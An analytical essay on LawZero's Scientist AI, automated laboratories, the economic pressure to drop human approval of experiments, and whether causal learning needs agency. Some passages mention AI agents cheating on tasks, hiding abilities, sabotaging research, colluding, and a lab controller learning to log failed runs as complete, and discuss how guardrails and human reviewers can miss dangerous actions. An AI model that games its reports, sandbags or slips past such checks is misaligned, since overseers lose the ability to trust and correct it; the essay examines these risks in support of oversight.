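Many of Gwern's other examples are choices that software can make without controlling laboratory equipment, such as which part of an image to examine closely or how long to work on a hard question.

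Gwern's example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is more relevant. It first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly and almost instantly. No one can simulate nerve cells that way, so AlphaGo is better evidence about research in which the experiments are software.

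As Gwern states, the claim that an agent can always match a tool holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. In a chemistry laboratory, it might learn this by ruining equipment. The comparison also leaves out the work needed to ensure that an agent capable of holding back actually does so.

In *TasteVal* and at the A-Lab, people were still better than the software at interpreting results, so the evidence from laboratories does not yet resemble the later years of advanced chess. People may not keep that advantage.

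Gwern cites a 2019 report in which the researcher Eric Drexler argued that tools for narrow fields would outcompete agents economically, despite the advantages of agency.

### What would a laboratory gain by dropping approval?

Suppose two equally good laboratories are racing for a patent worth 100 points to the winner and nothing to the loser. Each experiment has the same small chance of producing the discovery, so a laboratory's chance of winning is its share of the experiments the two complete. If both keep human approval, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 50 points.

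A laboratory that drops approval runs more experiments but also has more accidents, with an average loss of 10 points. The table uses the cycle times from the earlier examples and shows the result for a laboratory that drops approval while its rival keeps it. In the fourth column, the rival bears half the loss from accidents, perhaps because an accident at one laboratory brings stricter rules for both. In the last column, the law makes the laboratory that caused the accident pay for the entire loss.

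| Type of research | Cycle time with approval → without | Chance of winning | Points if it pays half the accident cost | Points if it pays all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the bench work | 14 → 13 days | 52% | 47 | 42 |
| Robots do the bench work | 4 → 3 days | 57% | 52 | 47 |
| Ten-minute software runs | 70 → 10 minutes | 88% | 83 | 78 |

With people at the bench, dropping approval is a bad idea even for a selfish laboratory, because 47 points is less than 50.

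With robots, a laboratory gains by dropping approval if its rival bears half the losses from its accidents. The rival then does better by dropping approval too, since that gives it 40 points instead of 38. Each ends up with 40, but would have had 50 if both had kept approval. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does what is best for itself and both are worse off as a result. But if each laboratory bears all the losses from its own accidents, neither gains by dropping approval, whatever the other does.

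With software experiments, the advantage of speed is so large that paying the full cost of accidents does not change the result.

Ordinary liability would be enough to solve the game in the robot example, although Bengio and colleagues say that only global coordination can solve such games. The numbers are invented, and the loss from an accident could be far more or less than 10 points, but the pressure to remove people clearly depends heavily on the kind of research.

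The winner may also fail to keep the benefit. A laboratory that publishes its results helps its rivals catch up. In OpenAI's project with Ginkgo Bioworks, for example, GPT-5 could draw on a rival team's paper. In medicine, a lead of a few weeks matters little when years of clinical trials follow, though it may decide who gets the patent.

If both laboratories drop approval, neither gains on the other, but the discovery arrives sooner. The table leaves out this benefit. Patients might prefer that outcome even if the laboratories do not.

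### Who is paying for automated laboratories?

Investors have put large sums into companies that want to automate the whole research cycle. Periodic Labs announced a $300 million seed round on 30 September 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round and the chip maker Nvidia and Jeff Bezos also took part. Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised Periodic Labs, describes the company's mission as automating scientific discovery with AI that learns from the literature and physical experiments.

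Periodic's first laboratory makes materials by mixing and heating powders, and its main goal is a superconductor that works at high temperatures. According to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, a profile written for investors, the company's autonomous laboratories run experiments from end to end. About eight months after the seed round, gentic.news reported that Periodic was raising at least another $500 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion, roughly six times its earlier value.

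Lila Sciences is building AI-run laboratories for chemistry, materials and the life sciences. Bloomberg's *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025) reported that Lila had raised $235 million in September 2025, after a $200 million seed round. Sacra's *Lila Sciences* puts the later round at $350 million by October, which probably includes the $235 million, and the company's total at $550 million. In June 2026 Lila was in talks to raise about $2 billion more, but the terms were not final.

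AI developers are also moving toward automated laboratories. Besides OpenAI's work with Ginkgo, Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026, with its Gemini models built in and a team of researchers overseeing the work.

Governments are encouraging automation too. The executive order that launched the US Genesis Mission in November 2025 required the Department of Energy to review, within 240 days, which federal laboratories had robotic facilities capable of AI-directed experiments. In Britain, ARIA, the agency where Rowstron and Chadha work, chose 12 "AI scientist" projects to receive about £500,000 each for nine months.

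This spending shows that investors and officials expect automation to pay. It is weaker evidence that they expect to remove human judgement, because a person can still choose the experiments in a robot laboratory. But a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on machines that can work all night has a strong reason not to leave them idle until someone arrives in the morning.

### When the experiments are software

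AI research is the field where people are easiest to remove from experiments. The experiments are usually programs, so a laboratory can automate them without buying robots or waiting for cells to grow. Outside review is rare, because biosafety committees and ethics boards seldom have a reason to look at a training run. *TasteVal* also showed that people cost far more than the software.

A lead in AI research may also grow instead of shrinking, because a better model can help design the next one. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. In the abstract of his 2026 talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio likewise attributes the rapid growth of these abilities partly to the commercial value of automating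 human work.

*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a proposed research programme, considers a future, within a year or two, in which groups of AI agents do research on their own for days or weeks at a time. The programme would study how people could still guide the work when the agents may lack good judgement, cheat on their tasks, hide their abilities or sabotage the research. People could not approve every experiment at that speed, so they would have to set the direction and check the results, which is closer to managing a department than to running the experiments themselves.

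The pressure to remove human review varies across AI research. Training a leading model takes so long that an hour for human approval adds almost nothing, and mistakes are expensive, so developers have good reason to keep the check. They are most likely to drop reviews of the thousands of small experiments that come before the large run.

### Forces that keep people involved

A reviewer can make research faster if she stops enough useless experiments. Suppose she spots a flawed suggestion and picks a better one in the same sitting. Her review then saves time overall if the share of experiments she rescues is larger than the share of the cycle she takes up:

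break-even share = approval time / (approval time + all other time)

In the laboratory with people at the bench, approval takes one day out of 14, so the reviewer has to rescue about 7 per cent of the experiments to make up for the time her review takes. With robots, she has to rescue 25 per cent. With ten-minute software runs and an hour of approval, she would have to rescue 86 per cent, which would be impossible unless the software was terrible. These figures count only time. If a bad run could wreck an expensive instrument, her review would be worth keeping even if she rescued far fewer experiments.

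Drug regulation requires human decisions at particular points. A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration and normally wait 30 days. Earlier safety studies, including those on animals, must have a named scientist as study director, who takes overall responsibility and signs any change to the protocol. Software that rewrote the protocol after every round would need the director's signature each time. But these rules do not cover exploratory research, the stage at which Co-Scientist and Robin found their drugs. Materials research, Periodic's field, has no equivalent of a clinical trial.

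Workplace safety law has a similar gap. US laboratories that use hazardous chemicals must have a written plan listing which operations need approval in advance. But the rules are meant to protect employees, and a laboratory run by robots has few of them. Automation could therefore make the work safer while removing one reason to have someone check it.

Liability is broader, since a company can be responsible for a fire or toxic leak whether or not anyone approved the experiment. Records showing that nobody had looked at the protocol might also help injured neighbours prove negligence. In the table, making laboratories pay for their own accidents was enough to protect human approval in robot laboratories. It would be much less effective against a disaster too large for the company to pay for, or against harm that nobody could trace to a particular experiment.

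Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and fear of many systems failing at once could slow or even stop the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

#### Could rivals agree to keep people in the loop?

Scientists have sometimes agreed to pause their research. In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers generally observed it until the following year, when attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. The pause was short and covered specific experiments that few laboratories could do.

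An agreement to keep human approval would have to last much longer, and it would be harder to check. An officer who reads each protocol leaves much the same record as one who clicks "approve" 200 times a day without reading. Inspectors could compare the number of approvals with the hours an officer worked, or slip in a few flawed protocols to see whether the officer refused them.

Bengio and colleagues hope that a safe way to get many of the benefits of AI would make it easier for countries to agree on rules. This seems right, because people are more willing to keep an agreement that requires them to give up little. If approving experiments in batches, or having an officer on call, cuts the delay from a day to an hour, a robot laboratory that broke the agreement would work only about 1 per cent faster, rather than 33 per cent faster.

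In 2012, Karnofsky answered a version of the competition argument in which programmers would build agents to gain power before their rivals did. He argued that anyone so reckless would ignore other safety advice too, so the answer was security measures that stop people launching unsafe agents. In a laboratory, robots could require a code from an authorised member of staff before starting. A manager who wanted to remove the human step would then have to change the equipment, which is harder to do quietly than changing a habit.

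### Arrangements between the two loops

A laboratory can automate part of the experimental cycle and leave the rest to people. The table lists some of these intermediate arrangements, the jobs that people give up in each, and whether a component with a goal enters the system.

| Arrangement | What people give up | Does a goal-directed component enter? |
|---|---|---|
| People approve each batch and robots follow a fixed protocol | Executing, and usually recording | No |
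| People approve a range and software chooses within it | Choosing within the range, as well as executing and recording | To a small degree, in the code that favours informative tests |
| A narrow controller runs the apparatus | Executing, including small decisions during a run | Yes, but one confined to the apparatus |
| A guardrail approves routine experiments and people approve the rest | Approving routine experiments | Not through the guardrail, if it works like the Predictor |

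For most bench research, *batches with a fixed protocol* look like the best option. The robots repeat steps a person has written, and the lead researcher still decides what to test. The laboratory keeps most of the speed of full automation, especially with large batches.

*Approving a range* saves more time. Suppose the safety officer allows any dose up to a limit, and the software searches for the toxic dose in ten rounds of three days each. The work takes 31 days, including one day for her approval, compared with 40 if she approves each round. But within that range the laboratory is running a closed loop. She also has to consider combinations, because a high dose and a high temperature might each be safe alone but dangerous together.

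In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a *narrow controller*, an agent trained for only one task and limited to actions within it, might be safe enough. One of their examples is an agent that operates robotic equipment for drug discovery. The Scientist AI could check the agent's actions as an extra safeguard. They add that these limits do not remove the risk entirely, and that several narrow systems might collude.

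A controller could also cause problems without any larger plan. If its training rewards completed runs, it may learn to record a failed run as complete. A separate instrument log would make this easier to catch. Without one, the person who chooses the experiments would be relying on results from a component whose reward depended on how those results looked.

*Sharing approval with a guardrail* appears in the same paper, where the guardrail can pass ambiguous or high-risk cases to people. This makes good use of a reviewer's time, but no person will see the experiments that the guardrail misclassifies as safe.

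She could inspect a random sample of the routine experiments. If five in 1,000 were dangerous and she inspected one in 20, she would have about a 23 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them. Sampling on that scale can reveal over time that the guardrail is unreliable, but it is a poor way to stop any particular accident.

Karnofsky's idea of removing reviews gradually faces a similar problem. Suppose an officer has checked 300 suggestions of one kind and found nothing wrong. The true rate of dangerous suggestions could still be as high as 1 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). That may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a dish of dead cells, but not if it is a lethal gas. She also can't infer much from this record about what the software will suggest when the research moves to a new question.

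### Where LawZero is heading

LawZero mainly plans to build a guardrail for agents that other companies have already made, so it is not relying on persuading laboratories to keep people in charge of experiments. Be Giant describes this guardrail as the Scientist AI's first use, and names Claude and Gemini as examples of the systems it would check. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

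LawZero now has public funding for this work. In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration on AI that identified LawZero's research as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). On 16 September they announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding for it (LawZero, 2026). The money will help pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

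The Logic reports that LawZero initially received 30 million US dollars in donations, which is probably the same money as Be Giant's figure of $40 million in a different currency. It also reports that LawZero later won a major grant from the Gates Foundation. Excluding that grant, LawZero's public and initial funding is less than half of the $850 million that Periodic and Lila had raised by October 2025.

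Bengio was already interested in agents when he founded LawZero, rather than turning to them later in response to the market. His founding post, *Introducing LawZero*, listed three uses for the Scientist AI: checking the actions of untrusted agents, proposing scientific hypotheses, and serving as a foundation for safe agents. In July 2026, LawZero said "agentic extensions" were a direction of its current research.

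LawZero sees a legitimate role for agency that is explicit in the Scaffold's code. By that standard, a program that chose experiments and sent them to robots could be legitimate if its goal was written in the code and a guardrail checked each action.

A company such as Periodic or Lila could therefore use LawZero's technology without adopting a human-run loop, by keeping its own agents in charge of the research and using the Scientist AI to approve their experiments. This would probably be safer than having no check, but a reliable automatic check would also strengthen the company's argument for removing the human one.

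## Does using human experimenters concede that learning a world model needs agency?

If a scientist AI has to ask people to run its experiments, a critic can say that it still depends on the agency its designers tried to leave out. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that nobody can work out the correct causal model without causal assumptions or actions. A correlation could mean that one thing causes the other, that something else causes both, or that the way people selected the data created a false pattern. The post argues that no amount of training data could fix this flaw in Bengio's plan, because the system would learn conditional probabilities, which are "inherently associative". It adds that reinforcement learning, the method Bengio considers most dangerous, is also the one that lets AIs learn new causal models.

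One commenter accepted the point about causal models but thought the necessary assumptions were easy to find. The commenter argued that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing causes another, so an AI could get much of its causal knowledge from the way people write. The reply was that such a system would be a "knowledge indexing AI", which could combine causal ideas people had already written down but, without interacting with its environment, would not be a scientist. The reply added that knowing causes come first would not help much.

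That last point is fair, since timing cannot rule out a hidden cause. But the literature also records past experiments, and a system that combined their results could reach conclusions nobody had written down.

The complaint about conditional probabilities is weaker than it sounds. In the earlier example of protein clumps and inflammation, suppose that inflammation causes the clumps. A system that only estimates conditional probabilities would learn two different figures from the laboratory's records:

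P(inflamed | clumps present, nobody intervened) = 0.8

P(inflamed | clumps present, technician added them at random) = 0.5

The lower figure is also the answer to the causal question, P(inflamed | do(clumps)). The system has learned it by association, from somebody else's action. It cannot learn the result of an untried intervention this way unless other data and assumptions determine that result.

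The objection combines three claims that are easier to judge separately:

- Some interventions have to happen somewhere.
- Somebody has to choose them for a purpose.
- The learner itself has to choose them and carry them out.

LawZero can accept that interventions have to happen, and it has little choice given the causal hierarchy theorem. By having humans run the experiments, it also largely accepts that interventions need a purpose, but it leaves the purpose to people. Fornasiere and colleagues write that human science is rightly "shaped by the questions and interests that impact human life". They propose a disinterested machine because they are not yet sure that AI can handle the responsibility that comes with such interests. They reject only the claim that would undermine their project, which is that the learner itself has to act.

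### Do interventions need a purpose?

An intervention can provide causal evidence even if it has no purpose, like a coin flip or the broken thermostat that overheated an incubator.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an agent can learn from random actions. The researchers built a small simulated world with 20 states and five possible actions, then trained an agent on records of what happened when actions were picked at random rather than for what they might reveal. With longer records, the agent could achieve goals that took more steps, and the researchers could extract a more accurate model of the world from its behaviour.

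Random choice works there because 20 states and five actions make only 100 combinations. Testing every pair of 1,000 drugs, with ten doses of each drug, would take about 50 million tests, or 137 years at a thousand a day. Random choices would get a ten-step protocol with five options at each step right about once in ten million attempts. A laboratory that ran experiments without a purpose would still learn something, but probably not what it needed to know.

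A randomised trial has a purpose even if a coin toss assigns the treatment, because someone decided to test a particular drug on particular cells and to measure inflammation. In a natural experiment, the purpose comes later, when someone realises that an accident, such as an incubator overheating, is informative.

In *Intuitive experimentation in the physical world*, Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues measured what purposeful action adds. Their participants saw simulated pucks sliding around a table and had to work out whether two of them attracted each other, repelled each other or did neither, and which, if either, was heavier. Some could drag the pucks with a mouse, while others only watched the pucks move by themselves. Pucks that repel each other rarely come close enough to show it, so the people who only watched recognised repulsion 53 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent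 for those who could push the pucks together.

In a second experiment, each participant had only one question to answer at a time. The researchers showed recordings of each person's actions to two other people, one with the same question and one with the other question. Each group had 40 people, and guessing would have been right a third of the time.

| Question | Moved the pucks | Watched, same question | Watched, different question |
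|---|---|---|---|
| Do the pucks attract or repel? | 73% | 73% | 57% |
| Which puck is heavier? | 61% | 50% | 46% |

People usually held the two pucks close together to test for a force. To compare weights, they threw them, shook them or knocked them into each other. Recordings made to answer one question were therefore less useful for answering the other, especially when the viewer wanted to know about force.

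Past researchers collected their data for their own reasons, so a scientist AI trained on the literature would often be using data that wasn't collected to answer its question. This is a good reason to run new experiments designed around that question, but it doesn't settle whether the AI itself has to care about the answer.

### Does the learner have to choose and act?

Psychologists call people who watch someone else's recorded choices *yoked* learners. Both people see the same data, so any difference in what they learn must come from something else, such as choosing, acting or paying attention. In the puck experiment, yoked learners who had the same question as the people they watched did just as well as them on force, but 11 points worse on weight.

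Other experiments have found a larger disadvantage to watching. Markant and Gureckis (2010), in *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*, asked 180 students to work out which of two channels an imaginary television antenna would receive. Each antenna was a circle with a line across it, and the channel depended on the circle's size, the angle of the line, or a combination of both. A third of the students designed antennas and found out which channel each one received. Another third saw randomly generated examples, and each of the rest saw the antennas that one student in the first group had designed, in the same order.

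The students who designed their own antennas were more accurate on both kinds of rule. Their yoked partners saw the same antennas and channels but did no better than the students who saw random examples.

MacDonald and Frank (2016), in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, repeated this kind of experiment with people recruited online and again found that yoked learners did worse than choosers. In a comparison without yoked learners, people who chose their own examples did better than people who saw random ones by a fairly large margin of 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original study.

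Tasks about cause and effect provide similar evidence. In *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004), people tried to identify a chain of causes by either intervening or observing. The interveners chose the correct causal model more often, and two further experiments ruled out better information as the explanation. Markant and Gureckis also cite a 2006 study by Sobel and Kushnir, in which people who chose their own interventions were more likely than yoked learners to find a hidden causal structure.

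#### Is the advantage in the hands or in the choice?

If people learn more because they physically act, a system that only suggests experiments will not get that benefit. But if they learn more because the data suit their own hypotheses, the system could get the same benefit when someone else runs the experiments it suggests.

In Sobel and Kushnir's study, people who carried out interventions that the researchers had assigned also learned less than people who chose their own, so physically performing the interventions was not enough to close the gap. In another experiment, people who watched were at less of a disadvantage when the order of the interventions made the reasoning behind them easier to follow.

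In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) attribute the advantage to what they call a hypothesis-dependent sampling bias. A student who suspects that large antennas receive channel 1 will test sizes near the point where she thinks the channel changes. She can then use the results to decide whether to revise her estimate of that point. If her yoked partner suspects that the angle matters, the same examples do little to test his idea.

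Their 2010 data fit this explanation. Designers did better when their antennas were close to the true boundary between the channels, but their yoked partners, who saw the same antennas, did not. Partners did better when the antennas happened to be close to the boundary they had in mind. This is suggestive, but the causation could be reversed. A partner who had already found the right boundary would see many examples near it, because the designers tended to test there.

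*Modeling Active and Passive Hypothesis Testing in Category Learning with ACT-R* (Dohnke and Russwinkel, 2026) reports that in the 2014 study of 240 people, those who chose their own examples did better than those who saw random ones on the one-feature rule but about the same on the two-feature rule. If choosing helped only by making people pay attention, it should have helped with both. People tend to expect rules about one feature, so they may have designed useless tests when the real rule combined two. However, the 2010 experiment and the 2016 replication found an advantage on both kinds of rule, which weakens this argument.

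Lagnado and Sloman found evidence that timing was a simpler explanation in their own task. People who intervene can assume that they caused whatever changes next. A laboratory could give an AI the same clue by recording when each intervention and each change happened.

The remaining gap in the puck experiment looks more like an effect of acting. People often judged a puck's weight by shaking it, since a heavy puck is slower to follow the mouse. The person holding the mouse knows where it is about to go, which Bramley and colleagues think may be crucial for interpreting how the puck responds. For people, good suggestions would not replace this advantage of acting. Software might be able to make up for lacking it by comparing a log of the mouse's movements with the puck's, because it could go through the recording as slowly as it needed.

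#### Would a machine have the same problem?

For a learner that applied Bayes' rule perfectly, it would not matter who chose the experiments, provided that the chooser relied only on information in the records. After a series of tests, the probability of a theory is proportional to:

P(theory) × [P(result | theory, test) for every test, multiplied together] × [P(choosing that test | earlier records) for every test, multiplied together]

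The last part is the same for every theory, so it cancels out when the learner compares them. In the search for a toxic dose, for example, someone who read the ten doses and their results would reach the same range as the person who chose them.

People can't keep track of every possible theory, which may be why they do worse as yoked learners. When Markant and Gureckis simulated the students, they assumed that each remembered only the last four examples. They also assumed that students who watched considered one rule at a time, while students who designed antennas considered five. The simulation reproduced the designers' advantage on the one-feature rule but not on the two-feature rule.

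Dohnke and Russwinkel built a different simulation, a program that considered one rule at a time and stored no earlier examples. It learned better from random examples than from ones it selected itself, whereas people learned the one-feature rule better from examples they selected. The program was very simple and could represent only one-feature rules, so it is a poor guide to how a large neural network would learn. But it shows that choosing examples may not help a machine the way it helps people.

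A real Predictor would only approximate Bayes' rule, so it might have some of the same trouble as the yoked students. If so, it should get data that test its own hypotheses, which people could provide by running the experiments it suggested. The system would then be more like a student who designs the antennas and has someone else build them than like one who only watches.

None of these psychology experiments tested that arrangement, in which one person designs the tests, another carries them out, and both see the results. Such a study would be cheap to run. If designers who never touched the equipment learned as much as designers who did, that would be good evidence that suggesting tests is enough to learn from them, at least for people.

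The benefit would shrink if people often ignored the suggestions. If a lead researcher chose tests to settle her own hypotheses, the system would become a yoked learner again. She may have good reasons, since she cares more about finding a treatment than about helping the system learn, but it might then need more experiments to resolve its own uncertainty.

MacDonald and Frank also found that people who saw random examples before designing their own improved more than people who did these in the opposite order, and that they designed more informative antennas. This is encouraging for a system that would learn from existing records before suggesting anything.

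### What could the learner still miss?

The Bayesian argument fails if the experimenter relies on something that isn't in the records. Suppose clumps have no effect on inflammation. A technician has 200 dishes, half of them already inflamed, and she can tell which by their cloudiness. Without thinking much about it, she adds clumps to 80 of the inflamed dishes and 20 of the others.

The records then show inflammation in 80 per cent of the dishes with added clumps and 20 per cent of the rest, as they would if clumps caused inflammation. A system that assumed she had chosen the dishes at random would calculate, from the treated dishes alone, odds of about 235 million to one in favour of the false theory. She could have corrected it by mentioning that she picked the cloudy dishes, but the form may not have included a question about how she chose them.

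A learner that controlled its own robot would at least have a record of how it picked the dishes. A human-run laboratory can get the same protection by having the technician follow a random list and report any departure from it. The learner also needs to know about everyday changes to an experiment. For example, FutureHouse's researchers used beads instead of the photoreceptor fragments that Robin had suggested, and a system unaware of the switch would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the result.

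Unplanned observations are harder to pass on. If a technician notices that treated cells have changed shape, but the form only has a box for the amount of protein, the observation may never reach the AI. Photographs and written notes would help, but she still has to notice the change and think it worth recording. An AI with its own cameras might also miss it if its designers had trained it to look only at protein.

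Physical skill may be the hardest thing to put in writing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Active Learning* lists several possible reasons why people learn well when they control their own learning, including choosing suitable material, exploring with a goal and linking movements to what they see and feel. A system can choose material through its suggestions, but it can't learn what it feels like when cells come loose from a dish.

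How much this matters depends on what the model is for. A model can probably predict how a drug affects nerve cells without learning how to hold a pipette. But it needs to account for how often technicians make mistakes with a difficult procedure, or it will overrate experiments that few people can do well. It can learn this from past results, as long as the laboratory records its failed attempts.

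### Do agents' world models show that world models need agents?

Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind show that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a world model. They don't show that only an agent can have one, so they don't support the critics.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents that still make good decisions after someone intervenes on their surroundings. Its example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment. She can't experiment with random decisions, so to treat patients well she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

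They proved that the best decisions under a large set of such interventions almost always determine the full causal model of everything that affects the agent's payoff. Slightly worse decisions determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the agent's losses when those losses are small.

A simple case shows how decisions can reveal causes. Suppose an agent bets on whether a culture is inflamed, without seeing it. We tell it that a technician will add clumps with probability q, and otherwise will give the culture a drug that always cures inflammation. When q is small, a good agent bets on "not inflamed". If it switches when q passes 0.625, the chance of inflammation at that point must be one in two:

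q × P(inflamed | do(clumps)) = 0.5, so P(inflamed | do(clumps)) = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

If clumps had no effect and half of all cultures were inflamed, the agent would have no reason to switch at any value of q below 1. So we can learn what clumps do from the agent's bets alone. The proof uses many more combinations of interventions to recover the rest of the causal model.

The 2025 theorem is about agents that can achieve many different goals, each with several steps. Richens and colleagues showed that we can work out from such an agent's choices how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. For an outcome with true probability P, the error is at most:

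√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the maximum number of steps in goals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. If P is 0.5 and the agent performs optimally on goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one must handle goals of up to 101 steps for the same bound to hold.

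An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action is an exception. They proved that its choices may contain no information about these probabilities, so it does not need a world model.

The theorems also have limits. The 2025 result assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its world and that the world's rules never change. Its proof shows that an agent's behaviour contains a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. The 2024 result applies to decisions that don't affect the environment, such as making a diagnosis, though its authors expect it could be extended.

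None of this establishes what else can have a world model. A ship's pilot has to know where the rocks are, but so does a chartmaker, who may work entirely from other people's measurements. Richens and colleagues describe passive oracles as "essentially world models" and, citing Bengio's 2025 paper, list them among the proposals that avoid agents.

The theorems also weaken the LessWrong post's point about reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt note that rewarding an agent for doing well in many situations gives it a reason to learn causes, but it still can't learn a causal model if its training data lack the information needed to identify one. Reinforcement learning can supply that information through the agent's actions, which are interventions, but not through the reward. Interventions by someone else could also supply it.

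An agent may also succeed without answering the question a scientist cares about. According to Richens and colleagues, an agent can pursue goals perfectly in a fixed environment by knowing what tends to follow each of its actions, without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. A laboratory robot could learn to keep cells healthy this way and still not know whether clumps cause inflammation.

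The critics have a stronger case when the world is too complicated or unpredictable for anyone to learn a good model in advance. The 2025 paper points out that an agent in such a world will have to keep learning as it acts, and that the speed of its interactions limits how fast it can learn. Learning will be slower still if people carry out each interaction. A human-run loop is therefore a poor choice for controlling something that changes from minute to minute, but a system that never acts can still learn from the results of experiments people run.

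### Do the AI and the people together form an agent?

Richens and Everitt describe agents as systems that choose actions to achieve some outcome and would act differently if they knew the consequences had changed. They give the example of a company that sets its prices to maximise profit and adjusts them when supply or demand changes.

By this definition, a laboratory with a human-run loop is an agent, because the lead researcher would choose another test if a supplier warned that the drug that blocks protein disposal had started to damage the measuring instrument. But the laboratory was already an agent before it had any AI, for the same reason that the company is one.

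The warning would also change the ranking of experiments, because a broken instrument provides no information. It would change the Predictor's estimates too, but a Predictor that works as designed would still have no preference about which test to run.

LawZero can accept all this, because it does not claim that the laboratory lacks goals. It wants to avoid a very capable system with goals that nobody chose and nobody can change. When the lead researcher holds the goals, other people can argue with her, replace her or take her to court.

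A laboratory can test whether the experimenter really holds the goals that direct its research. If she switches from nerve disease to crops, the AI's suggestions become just as useful for her new question, and the experiments change with it, then her goals are directing the research. But if she always runs the first experiment on the list, her goals make little difference beyond the question she typed in. The way managers fund and retrain a laboratory's systems can also make it drift towards a goal that no one there has, such as studying whatever is easiest to predict.

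Even if people hold the goals, those goals may be bad. Richens and Everitt prove that a good enough causal model lets someone find good decisions for any objective that depends on the things it models. A model that can help a researcher protect nerve cells could therefore help someone else poison them. A Scientist AI would have no desire to do either, but the person using it could.

Treating the AI and its users as one agent is therefore most useful as a warning that it matters who the users are. Fornasiere and colleagues say that access to their system will have to be restricted and regulated. They suggest that a public version answer only questions about facts, and not questions about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a particular drug. Another copy of the system would block questions likely to lead to serious harm. Under those rules, the lead researcher could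 not ask which experiment a great biologist would run next, but she could still ask how likely each result was under each theory, then decide for herself which question was worth an experiment.
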